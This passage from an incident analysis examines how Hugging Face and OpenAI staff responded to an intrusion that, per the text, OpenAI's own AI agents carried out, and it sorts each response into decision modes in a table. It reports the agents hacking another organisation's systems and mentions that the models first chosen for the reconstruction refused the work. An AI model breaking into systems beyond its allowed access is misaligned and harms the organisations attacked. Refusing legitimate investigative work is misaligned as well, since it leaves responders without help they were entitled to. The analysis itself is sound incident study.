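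Hugging Face's staff cancelled credentials to shut off some of the access without waiting to identify the attacker, much as the airline crews reduced thrust on the damaged engines before investigating. If the staff did this to gain time for the investigation, it was planned control. But they may have cancelled every credential they could because they had no idea what else to do. The public accounts give neither their reasons nor the hour at which they acted.

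The table sets out what is publicly known about the people involved and how far it allows anyone to assign a mode.

| Period | What people did | Likely mode |
|---|---|---|
| May to early July | OpenAI staff missed warning signs or did not act on them | Cannot be assigned: nobody has described their workload or reasons |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system it had set up beforehand | Tactical preparation; nothing on the first hours after the alarm |
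| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face cut off access and contained the attack | Cannot be assigned: no times or alternatives on record |
| July, exact days unclear | Hugging Face reconstructed the events with AI agents, after its first choice of models refused | Probably tactical, since the evaluation was detailed |
| By 21 July | OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible | Cannot be assigned |

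The single "probably" in the table rests on the company's own public description, which naturally presents the work as orderly. An account written after an event tends to make it look more planned than it was, as Hollnagel argued about sequences of decisions in general. The 16 July disclosure is less prone to this than the later reports, because Hugging Face published it while the investigation was still going on.

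Detailed records exist, but they are mostly about the AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's initial response, including how it detected and investigated the behaviour and identified other affected organisations. Assigning a mode would also require knowing how much time the responders thought they had, which options they rejected and what they expected each step to achieve. The independent researchers who analysed the incident could not supply this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, a period that ended just as the response at Hugging Face was getting under way.
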